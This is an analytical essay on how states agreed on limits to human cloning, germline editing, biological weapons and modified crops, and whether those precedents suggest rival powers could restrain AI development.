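# International limits on human genetic engineering: how rival states agreed on them, and what they show about governing artificial intelligence

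## The techniques, the disputes and the kinds of agreement

Human genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration or copying of human genetic material. Since the early 1970s, biologists have learned to join DNA from different species, to make an embryo from a single body cell, and to rewrite chosen stretches of a genome. Governments have argued over each of these techniques. Some disputes ended in treaties, others in non-binding statements, and at least one in deadlock. The history covers biological weapons and modified crops as well as medicine, because all three share much of the same laboratory work.

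### Three techniques

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. They cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into a carrier, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria). Then they let the carrier multiply, and the gene multiplies with it, as the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Cloning Fact Sheet* describes. A bacterium that carries the human gene for insulin will make human insulin. The same method lets plant breeders give a crop a gene from an unrelated species. It also lets someone put a toxin gene into a microbe that never had one, which worried the technique's inventors.

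To clone by nuclear transfer, researchers remove an egg's chromosomes, insert the nucleus of a body cell from the individual they want to copy, and stimulate the egg to divide. If this works, the egg develops into a blastocyst, an embryo of roughly 100 cells, in about five days. In reproductive cloning, researchers then transfer the blastocyst to a uterus to try to produce a birth. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, they take stem cells from inside the blastocyst, which destroys it. They hope to grow those cells into tissue that a patient's immune system will tolerate because it carries the patient's own genes. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) stresses that nothing is placed in a uterus in research cloning.

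The shared first half has caused a great deal of political trouble. A law against making cloned embryos stops both kinds of cloning, but one that bans only implanting them lets laboratories make and destroy as many as they like. The National Research Council reported that the US Congress was considering bills that would, for this reason, have banned some stem cell research along with cloned babies.

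Genome editing changes DNA in place. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, pairs an enzyme that cuts DNA with a guide molecule that steers it to a matching sequence. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or insert new DNA supplied by the researchers. Older tools could also cut at a chosen site, but they were slow and difficult to use. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) compares CRISPR to a word processor's find-and-replace function.

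The type of cell that researchers edit matters most to lawmakers. A change to body (somatic) cells is not passed on to the patient's children, and doctors have already tried such edits against sickle-cell disease. The germline consists of eggs, sperm, early embryos and the cells that give rise to them. A change there can pass to descendants, but only if somebody starts a pregnancy. A state can therefore consistently license embryo-editing research, which does not proceed to a pregnancy, and imprison people for heritable genome editing, which does.

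### Where states divided

The earliest limit dates from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, although each had maintained a large biological warfare programme and had little reason to trust the other.

The quarrel over embryos had little to do with those blocs. It was about whether a human embryo has the moral standing of a person from the start. If it does, research cloning creates a person in order to destroy one, and a ban on reproductive cloning alone looks like permission for something worse. If it doesn't, a ban on research cloning denies sick people a possible treatment because of a belief they may not share. The split was only roughly between religious and secular states, though diplomats usually describe it that way. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*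 records that in 2003 Costa Rica and the United States, among many others, sponsored one draft resolution while China, Britain and Japan sponsored a rival. Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the whole matter, and China, Russia, Britain and France voted with Iran.

Modified crops divided exporting states from importing ones. Exporters of modified maize want to ship it abroad without special permission, and wary importers want the right to turn it away. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 gives importers legal grounds for refusal without banning the crops, as the International Trade Centre's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity* explains. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) names 173 parties. The United States, Canada, Argentina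 and Australia, all large farm exporters, are not among them. Trade can't fully explain who joined, though, because Brazil exports enormous amounts of modified soya and has been a party since 2004.

Rich and poor countries have also disagreed, mostly over access to technology. Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, as the United Nations (2025) summarises it, parties must carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. But much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also be used to make weapons, and forty-two countries coordinate their export controls on such goods through a voluntary body, the Australia Group. The dispute continued at talks in Geneva in August 2026, where, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), exporting countries wanted to keep sovereign control over what they transfer,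 and importing countries wanted some way to counter refusals.

### What each kind of agreement can compel

A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. Signing is only a statement of intent, and some states sign but never ratify. The Oviedo Convention of 1997 is a treaty on medicine and human rights from the Council of Europe, a body of European states separate from the European Union. The Council's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows that 31 states have ratified it and six, including Italy and Sweden, have only signed. A treaty takes effect only after a minimum number of states ratify it, which was five for Oviedo and fifty for the Cartagena Protocol.

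Even a state that ratifies can carve out exceptions. Denmark, Norway and Croatia entered reservations to Oviedo so that their doctors could go on transplanting bone marrow from a child to a parent, which the convention doesn't allow. These three remain bound by its ban on heritable changes. The Netherlands tried something subtler with the convention's later protocol against cloning human beings. It declared on signing that "human being" meant only someone who has been born, a reading that would take cloned embryos out of the ban. (It has never ratified the protocol anyway.)

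A treaty cannot bind a state that stays out. It seldom binds scientists or companies directly, so governments have to pass their own laws to regulate them. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a 2001 amendment to the criminal law and a 2021 biosecurity law among the measures by which China carries out that treaty. Parties also cannot use a treaty to catch cheats unless it provides for verification, meaning inspection, monitoring or exchange of data. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can enter sites and take samples, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party to the latter that suspects another may ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each hold a veto there.

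Declarations bind nobody, and lawyers group them with guidelines and codes of conduct as soft law. States adopt them by vote or by consensus, meaning that no state formally objects, though some may be very reluctant in private. Defenders of declarations usually argue that they give legislators and ethics committees a text to copy. Governments also give up very little by accepting one, which helps explain how opposed governments manage to do so.

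Penalties come from national law. Canada makes it a crime to alter the genome of an embryo so that descendants can inherit the change. Britain has a public authority that licenses embryo research clinic by clinic, and those who bypass it face fines or prison. Other governments restrict heritable editing less directly, and WHO's *Human genome editing* (2021), a governance framework by an expert committee of the World Health Organization, describes several of their methods. The United States has no statute against heritable genome editing, but Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration to spend money reviewing applications for trials, and no trial can lawfully begin without that review. A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui, who made the first known gene-edited babies, of practising medicine without a licence, because the criminal law then had no offence that fitted better. When a geneticist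 wanted to follow him in 2019, Russia's health ministry relied on a 2012 decree about fertility treatment.

All of these laws apply only within the countries that passed them, so the WHO committee tells regulators to ask whether a researcher could do the forbidden work in another country without fear of punishment at home. Statutes are also slow to change, which is a drawback when the technique develops faster than parliament can amend the law.

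A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, and its force depends on who declares it. Scientists may ignore a moratorium that their colleagues call for, but one imposed by a legislature is legally binding until it expires. The American budget clause works much like a legislative moratorium, since Congress must renew it every year.

Professional guidelines are, on paper, the weakest instrument, but funders and courts can give them force. The rules for recombinant DNA that about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975 were voluntary. A funder can make compliance with guidelines a condition of a grant, and the WHO committee observed that where one national funder dominates, it may in effect govern almost the entire field. The committee also warned that withdrawing public money can push research into private laboratories, where governments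 see less of it. Courts may consider professional guidelines when they judge whether a doctor was negligent. These pressures do little to restrain a privately funded researcher who doesn't care about their reputation.

Rivalry between states also affects guidelines. In 2021, Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on a set of biosecurity principles called the Tianjin Guidelines. When the Geneva negotiators reached a sentence mentioning them in August 2026, the United States proposed deleting it. China replied that it had already agreed to weaken "endorse" to "acknowledge" and would accept nothing weaker.

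### The agreements from 1972 to 2026

A treaty's membership matters as much as its wording. The Biological Weapons Convention is close to universal. Eight states remained outside it after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* (2024) lists Egypt and Syria among the states that signed without ratifying, and Israel among those that did neither. The other treaties have larger gaps in membership.

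| Year | Instrument | Binding? | Who stayed out | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Yes | Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia, Syria | Developing, making, stockpiling or keeping biological weapons |
| 1975 | Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA | No | Does not apply: a meeting of scientists wrote them | Certain high-risk experiments, such as copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms |
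| 1997 | Oviedo Convention (in force 1999) | Yes | United States, China, Russia, Britain, Germany and others | Changes intended to pass to descendants |
| 1997 | UNESCO declaration on the human genome | No | No member objected; the United States was then outside UNESCO | Reproductive cloning |
| 1998 | Cloning protocol to the Oviedo Convention (in force 2001) | Yes | The same five; France signed but did not ratify | Cloning human beings |
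| 2000 | Cartagena Protocol (in force 2003) | Yes | United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile, Russia and others | Sending modified organisms for release into a country without its prior consent |
| 2005 | UN Declaration on Human Cloning | No | 34 states voted against, including China, Britain, France, India and Japan | All human cloning "incompatible with human dignity" |
| 2021 | WHO framework on human genome editing | No | Does not apply: an expert committee wrote it | Nothing; it offers advice |
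| 2026 | Draft report on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention | Unfinished in August | Iran, Russia and the United States objected to parts of it | Nothing new; it would create bodies for scientific advice and technical aid |

### Three senses of survival

The claim that one of these agreements survived the disagreement around it can mean three things, which are easily confused.

Agreement can mean adoption, where states accept a text although they are still arguing. The evidence for this, a vote or a list of ratifications, is easy to find but thin. The UN adopted its cloning declaration in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and the states that voted against it took on no new obligation.

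Agreement can mean endurance, that states have not since abandoned what they agreed. The test is whether members stay and whether they keep the agreement working, and they can do one without the other. At the annual meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in December 2025, members could not agree on a programme of work or even on rules of procedure, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Yet the treaty gained two members that year, and *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the norm as still strong but the institutions as stuck.

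Agreement can also mean obedience, which is the sense most people care about and the hardest to establish. The Soviet Union adopted the ban on biological weapons and never renounced it, but went on making anthrax, as a leak that killed about seventy people in Sverdlovsk in 1979 eventually revealed. A state may also keep a rule it never wanted to break, so compliance is evidence that an agreement works only where somebody was able to break it and wanted to. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only live birth from 277 cloned embryos, so the absence of cloned children may owe as much to cloning's low success rate as to any declaration.

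These distinctions matter for artificial intelligence, where the main rivals are the United States and China. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties and no inspectors, is the only treaty in the table that binds both of them. China joined the Cartagena Protocol and the United States did not, neither joined Oviedo, and they voted on opposite sides over cloning. Their agreement on the Convention can be read as encouraging, since a weapons ban ought to be the hardest kind of limit for rivals to accept. It can also be read as a warning, since many strategists already thought germs were poor weapons, and nobody in Washington or Beijing thinks that about AI. The dispute is over whether this history gives rival powers any reason to expect that they could agree on limits to AI and then keep them.

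## The view that rival states can agree to leave a technology unused

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments can refuse to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, because they have already set limits on nuclear weapons, space weapons, eugenics and "the bioengineering of humans". His institute campaigns for such a refusal. One of his examples is that no army has raised cloned or genetically engineered soldiers. He thinks that somebody probably could, and that armies "have chosen not to do this, rather than being prevented by others".

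Aguirre admits that attempts to stop great powers from building something they badly want have a poor record. In his plan, China and the United States would therefore first decide separately, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. He hopes they will do so once they see that such a system would take power away from whoever built it. They would then sign an agreement with strong verification, so that neither has to wonder whether the other is cheating. If he is right, this should be easier than most arms control, since neither side would be giving up anything it still wanted. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium, contrary to the common assumption that a pause must go against a state's interest.

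*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says more bluntly that "Humanity absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress." Apart from the control of uranium enrichment, its examples are mostly domestic American rules, such as drug approvals, building rules and licensing exams for hairdressers. Yudkowsky and Soares think the United States regulates many of these things far too much. The examples show that a government can slow down its own citizens. But countries don't fear falling behind a rival in a field like hairdressing, so these examples show little about whether rival states can agree to leave a technology unused.

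### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who worked on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, looked for better examples and has collected "about 160 candidate cases" in which people delayed a technology, held back from it, or developed it and then gave it up. He says many need much more analysis.

He describes about twenty such cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. Governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills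 for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

Maas argues that we underestimate how often states hold back from building a weapon, because such cases are easily forgotten. People remember the weapons that somebody built and the treaties that failed to prevent them, while weapons that nobody built get little mention in the historical record, if any. When people do come across such a case, they tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

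Maas is probably right about that, but his collection can't show how often states hold back, because nobody has a matching count of the tempting technologies they went ahead and built. Few of the cases involve agreements between rivals. Many were decisions by one government about its own projects, and the sawmills hardly count as restraint. Maas himself says that governments sometimes held back because of cost, doubts about feasibility or a feud between departments. He finds only a few cases in which concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have decided the matter. One of the better examples is the end of weather control programmes after the Vietnam War, which he credits to treaties.

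*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a narrower search by AI Impacts, a research group. The group looks for cases where somebody had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology and still refrained or hesitated. Its early case studies cover geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The sawmills would not qualify, because the investors thought they were obeying the law, but it is much harder to say whether human cloning would.

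### Human cloning from Dolly to 2026

Writers on AI cite human cloning as a successful ban even when they otherwise doubt bans. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, warns that prohibition seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore. But it names human cloning, along with biological and chemical weapons, as a red line that worked.

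News of Dolly the sheep broke on 23 February 1997. President Clinton soon declared a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning research, and many other governments took similar steps. Dave Karpf, an American scholar of technology and politics, recalls in a 2024 essay how futile this looked to the writers of *WIRED* magazine, whose back issues he has studied. Between 1997 and 2002 they insisted that human cloning was coming whatever governments did. If public money dried up, a privately funded rogue laboratory would do the work, or China would. The cover for March 1998 showed a blond child who was supposedly a clone born in 1999. Another cover story, in February 2001, predicted a human clone within twelve months. Michael Bishop, the president of a cloning company called Infigen, told its author that somebody must be doing it already because it was "too bloody easy". (Infigen lost a patent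 case in 2003 and promptly shut down.)

Richard Seed, a physicist and failed biotech entrepreneur, announced that he would clone a human before any government could forbid it. "Cloning is inevitable," he wrote in *WIRED* in 1998. "If I don't do it, someone else will." He seems to have done nothing, according to *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020). Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised the first human clone within two years. Both later said they had started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth.

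The Raëlians, a religious movement who believed that aliens had told them to clone people, went further than Seed by renting premises. About three months after the news of Dolly, they founded a company, Clonaid, under a biochemist named Brigitte Boisselier. It ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped it, and then moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002, Clonaid announced that a cloned baby called Eve had been born the day before, and by 2004 it claimed to have produced fourteen clones. It never allowed independent tests of the children, which it said was to protect their privacy, and few people believe its claims.

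Nobody at the time could get a cloned human embryo to survive for even five or six days. Hwang Woo Suk, a South Korean scientist, reported in 2004 that he had done it, but by the end of 2005 his results had turned out to be fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone monkey embryos. It obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007 and from cloned human embryos in 2013, and other laboratories soon repeated the work. Mitalipov wanted stem cells and did not try to start a pregnancy. Qiang Sun, Zhen Liu and their colleagues in China announced the first primates cloned from body cells in January 2018. About 80 cloned monkey embryos had produced six pregnancies and two live births.

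Most of the bans were old by then. About 70 countries with different political systems banned the creation of human clones after Dolly, according to TechRadar's *20 years after Dolly the Sheep*. Britain, France and Germany forbid it, as does China, which relied for years on ministry rules and in 2021 made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo. The United States, by contrast, has no federal law against human cloning, according to TIME for Kids' *Clones, Clones, Everywhere*, but anyone who wanted to try would need the FDA's approval, and the closure in West Virginia suggests that the agency was prepared to act. These governments acted separately, and the United Nations' attempt at a cloning treaty failed.

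In 2026, thirty years after Dolly's birth, Dushyanthen reports in *30 years since Dolly the sheep* that human cloning "has not become a reality", though companies in China and the United States will clone a customer's cat or dog. In July 2026 Bryan Johnson, a wealthy man who is trying to reverse his own ageing, said that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*, explains that Johnson had only a dish of his own adult cells, reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones.

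The other story is about R3 Bio, a Californian startup. In an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, had pitched "brainless clones" as backup human bodies. R3 Bio categorically denies this, according to Silicon Canals, and describes its work as growing nonsentient animal "organ sacks" to replace animal testing. Even on the magazine's account, Schloendorn had only pitched the idea, and nobody has reported a birth.

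### From an empty record to a conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument from cloning to AI runs like this:

1. Well-informed people thought that human cloning was inevitable.
2. Some people wanted to do it and said so in public.
3. Governments with very different politics each forbade or restricted it.
4. Nobody has verifiably done it.
5. So the governments' restraint is the reason it didn't happen, and rival governments could restrain themselves over AI too.

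Karpf documents the talk of inevitability well, although some of his sources, like Bishop, had a business to promote. He thinks people call a technology inevitable to avoid arguing that it is desirable, which changes the question from "if" to "when". He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI does the same by treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable people across most kinds of thinking, as something that somebody else will almost certainly build if OpenAI doesn't. This is a good reason to distrust the word "inevitable", but it isn't evidence that AGI is avoidable, since people who were wrong about cloning could still be right about another technology.

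The evidence that no cloned child has been born is about as strong as evidence for a negative can be. A secret birth is possible, because a cloned child would look like any other, but most of the people who talked about cloning in those years wanted publicity.

The weakest step in the argument is attributing the absence of human clones to government restraint. Greely, a Stanford law professor who has followed the subject closely, doesn't know why nobody tried. He points out that many countries never banned cloning and that the laws barely changed after the early 2000s. There are also still people who might want a clone, such as bereaved parents, young scientists hoping to become famous, and egocentric billionaires, whose number has grown. After Mitalipov cloned human embryos, and even more so after monkeys were cloned in China, Greely would have expected someone like Seed or Clonaid to come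 forward. Nobody did, which he calls "a real mystery". If the law had been the only obstacle, somebody could have moved to a country without a ban, much as Clonaid left West Virginia for the Bahamas.

Seed, Antinori and the Raëlians all made their announcements when nobody could clone a human embryo. From 2013 several laboratories could, but none of them announced any wish to produce a baby. As far as anyone knows, then, the bans never had to stop anyone both willing and able to break them, so cloning doesn't show whether they would have held. Cloning's low success rate may also have put people off, as VICE's *20 Years After Dolly the Sheep, We're No Closer to Cloning Humans* reported.

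Karpf has a more convincing account of how governments could have made a difference despite such patchy laws. He imagines a university team secretly cloning a child, as the scientists in *WIRED*'s 1998 story do. They would have had to lie to their ethics board and falsify their annual reports. If the university found out, it would have fired all of them, and the junior researchers would never have worked in science again. They would have taken these risks for a technique that hardly ever worked. They would also have struggled to find private funding, because basic research is expensive and investors seldom pay for it until somebody has shown that the science works. Governments could therefore discourage cloning by withholding money and approval from the ordinary institutions where competent people work, without having to catch any rogue geniuses.

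This explains more than the idea that laws deterred billionaires, but it also makes cloning a poor guide to AI. Karpf concludes that, in general, public money helps determine which way a technology develops, but *Keep the Future Human* describes large companies that already put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI. Those companies would carry on even if a government cancelled every research grant in the field.

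### What Maas concedes

Maas is more cautious than many who share his hopes. He calls restraint a backup strategy, and allows that it may prove undesirable and that any one route to it may have poor prospects. His Verfassungsblog essay identifies some features that seem to have helped when a state held back on its own. Development was long and its payoff uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way. Sometimes a single institution controlled the whole line of work and could end it with one decision. Sometimes the public disliked the idea. These features, he writes, "appear absent or less strong for AI". He adds that AI lacks many of the features that allowed states to agree on weapons bans, so he expects difficulty whether governments act alone or together.

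His point about profit is easy to understand. A laboratory that had only partly worked out how to clone a baby had nothing to sell to prospective parents, and only a small trade in cloned pets and polo ponies has developed. An AI company can sell each model while it trains the next one.

Maas doesn't think this settles the matter. He suggests that lawyers look beyond treaties to whatever shapes a government's choices, including how officials picture the technology and where investment in hardware goes. Aguirre makes a more specific proposal, based on hardware, that would also get around the problem of private money. The most capable AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. Governments that could not cut off funding for AI research might still be able to restrict its supply of chips,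 or have limits built into the chips themselves. People who wanted to clone humans never depended on so few suppliers, and no government had to test whether it could cut off such a supply.

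## The view that the limits held because little was given up

Low demand may be enough to explain why nobody has cloned a person, with no need to credit strict ethics boards or farsighted governments. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg looks at attempts to control inventions from margarine to nuclear weapons, and writes that the ban on human cloning seems to have worked "simply because the demand for the technology is very low".

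A government that banned reproductive cloning gave up very little. The industry would have served only bereaved parents and a few billionaires who wanted copies of themselves, and even they would have got a baby who shared the original's genes but was a different person. An army that cloned its best soldier would have had to wait about eighteen years for the recruit and then train him like any other. Generals had no reason to fear that a rival was cloning soldiers, so governments did not need inspectors to check. Any country that allowed cloning would probably also have had to answer for infants who died or were born with defects.

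People who doubt that AI can be stopped often make this reply when somebody mentions cloning. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) argued that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because any country that broke the agreement could become immensely rich. A reader replied that a taboo might be enough, and asked how many human clones had been born in a world without one. Barnett answered that several well-funded companies were already trying to build AGI, and that he didn't think this had ever been true of cloning. He guessed that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas training an AGI would eventually cost about one million dollars, after which anybody could copy it. He also doubted that many people were disgusted by GPT-4.

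The prices are guesses, but Barnett is right about the companies, though Clonaid comes closest to an exception. His post compares an AI pause to the campaign against tax havens, which survive because each haven profits by undercutting everyone else. A haven for human cloning would have attracted little business beyond Clonaid.

### How often cloning works

*Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) describes the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The team fused 277 udder cells with eggs whose chromosomes had been removed. Only 29 of the resulting embryos developed far enough to transfer, and one of the 13 ewes that received them became pregnant. The team also cloned sheep from fetal and embryonic cells. Across all three cell types, 62% of the fetuses died before birth, compared with about 6% after natural mating, and one of the eight lambs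 born alive died within minutes.

The two cloned macaques that Sun and Liu's team in Shanghai announced in 2018 came from 79 embryos made with fetal cells, according to Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018). Copying a living person requires cells from somebody already born, and the team's attempt with adult cells went much worse. It produced 22 pregnancies in 42 surrogates but only two babies, according to HealthDay's *Cloning by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer Feasible in Monkeys* (2018). Both died within hours, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Meet Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, the First Monkey Clones* (2018). GeekWire reports that the two experiments used 260 embryos in total, so about 180 were made with adult cells.

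Results soon improved. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, used skin cells from a 16-month-old monkey to produce five babies, all alive when the team submitted the paper. Rhesus monkeys, a related species, proved harder to clone. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear*, got one live birth from 484 embryos, and that monkey died within a day.

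| Attempt | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births | Alive after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, from adult cells (born 1996) | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Macaques from fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Macaques from adult cells (2018) | about 180 | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Macaques from a young adult's cells (2019) | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, usual method (2024) | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
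| Rhesus monkeys, replaced placenta (2024) | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Even at the 2019 rate, someone cloning people would need about thirteen surrogate mothers for each live baby, and most of the pregnancies would fail. Nobody knows whether cloning would work better or worse in humans than in monkeys.

An early embryo has an inner cluster of cells, which becomes the body, and an outer layer, which helps form the placenta. Liao and colleagues found that the placentas of cloned monkeys were overgrown and calcified, so in their last experiment they moved the inner cluster of a cloned embryo into the outer layer of an ordinary fertilised one. A healthy male was born and lived for more than two years. One birth from eleven transfers is weak evidence of a great advance, because the team started with 113 cloned embryos to get those eleven, and a single birth is too few to establish a success rate.

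Cloned animals that are born alive aren't always healthy, either. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* reports that 18,649 embryos led to 243 live piglets, of which only 97 were healthy. Others had enlarged tongues, deformed legs or hernias, or died soon after birth. Many of these pigs also carried altered genes, so cloning may not have caused every defect.

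### What parents could already get

By the time Dolly the sheep was cloned, most people who wanted a child of their own had safer choices than cloning. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise eggs in a dish and transfer an embryo to the uterus. If a man's sperm can't reach or enter the egg, doctors can inject a single sperm into it. If one partner has no usable eggs or sperm, the couple can use a donor's, but the child won't be genetically related to that partner.

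There is little medical need for heritable genome editing or cloning because embryo screening can already prevent many inherited diseases. Doctors first used screening in pregnancies around 1990. They remove a few cells from each IVF embryo, test them for the family's mutation and transfer an embryo without the disease. If a child falls ill only with two faulty copies of a gene and each parent carries one, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of the disease, so a couple with several embryos can usually find a healthy one. Screening fails if both parents have the disease, because every embryo will inherit it, but such couples are rare.

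Cloning could still offer a genetic child to someone who makes no eggs or sperm, or to a single person who doesn't want a donor, but the demand is small. Research cloning has also lost much of its appeal. Greely points out that since 2007 scientists have been able to turn ordinary human skin cells into something like embryonic stem cells, without eggs or embryos. Fewer laboratories therefore have a reason to practise the steps needed to clone a baby.

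### IVF as a test of the theory

If the ban on cloning lasted only because few people wanted clones, we would expect limits to fail wherever a technique is useful. IVF is a good test, since its reputation was once nearly as bad as cloning's. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the IVF pioneers Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe. That year James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, told Edwards in public that the work would mean accepting infanticide. The Catholic Church condemned IVF and still does.

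Edwards and Steptoe found private money and carried on. Their first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, after nearly a decade of work in which about a hundred embryo transfers had led to only a handful of pregnancies. That was hardly better than the Shanghai team's results with monkeys, so a low success rate doesn't stop people who badly want the result. But IVF's failures were mostly pregnancies that never began, which are much easier to accept than deformed babies. Clinics have since helped produce more than ten million children. Costa Rica's constitutional court banned IVF in 2000, but couples who could afford it went abroad, and in 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against the ban.

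The prediction fits the history of IVF, which succeeded despite disapproval and a shortage of public money, although no international agreement ever restricted it. American limits on embryo research were little more effective. In 1996 Congress stopped federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Sandberg notes that private money kept the work going and that some states began funding it to keep laboratories from moving overseas.

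But usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because many governments would like nuclear weapons and few have them. Sandberg attributes this partly to political pressure and partly to the difficulty of getting the materials. He concludes that bans can work if hardly anyone wants the technology, if it needs large, expensive and visible equipment, or if a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply in a back room. Cloning is a good example of a limit that survived because demand was low.

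### Cases where the temptation was larger

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* offers better examples than cloning. It counts only restraint that came from concern about harm to others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in the three cases the group has investigated. It also lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case that the group has not investigated.

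| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held people back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local and national opposition, accidents and costly rules |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for Covid-19 | Ethics boards, which get the blame for harm but little credit for speed |

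These sums are far larger than anything a cloning clinic could have earned, but they are very rough. Korzekwa, who drew the lessons from the three cases, thinks much of the resistance to nuclear power was a bad mistake.

He describes one way opposition can reinforce itself. Builders normally learn to make a thing more cheaply as they make more of it. When protests and regulation slowed the building of nuclear plants from about 1970, the industry lost much of that practice, so its plants stayed expensive and fewer people wanted them. Opponents of geoengineering argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also blocked the experiments that might show whether it is. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) counts two attempts at outdoor experiments since 2010, neither of which went ahead.

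The countries and companies that held back might have captured only a small part of these trillions. A large country would gain only about $10 billion a year from doing the geoengineering itself, at most a hundredth of the benefit to the world, according to the same case study's estimate. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with levees. Pfizer and Moderna might not have sold many more vaccines by finishing two months sooner. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty over who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

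The restraint over geoengineering may also be weakening as investors find a way to profit. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing such technologies for a strategic edge. Raising money is far short of deployment, but growing interest as the potential gains become clearer is roughly what the low-demand theory would predict.

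The three cases count against the theory's strongest form. People gave up valuable things, including tens of billions of dollars a year that Korzekwa thinks the United States could have saved by replacing coal with nuclear power. But none of them did so because a rival state had promised to do the same. Italy, for example, banned nuclear reactors while France kept building them.

### Whether the bans themselves reduced the demand

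Defenders of the bans can reply that demand for cloning is low because governments and public opinion discouraged it. Eugenics, which Barnett's critic mentioned, was popular in polite society until the Nazis disgraced it. Few people now ask for it, presumably at least partly because of that disgrace.

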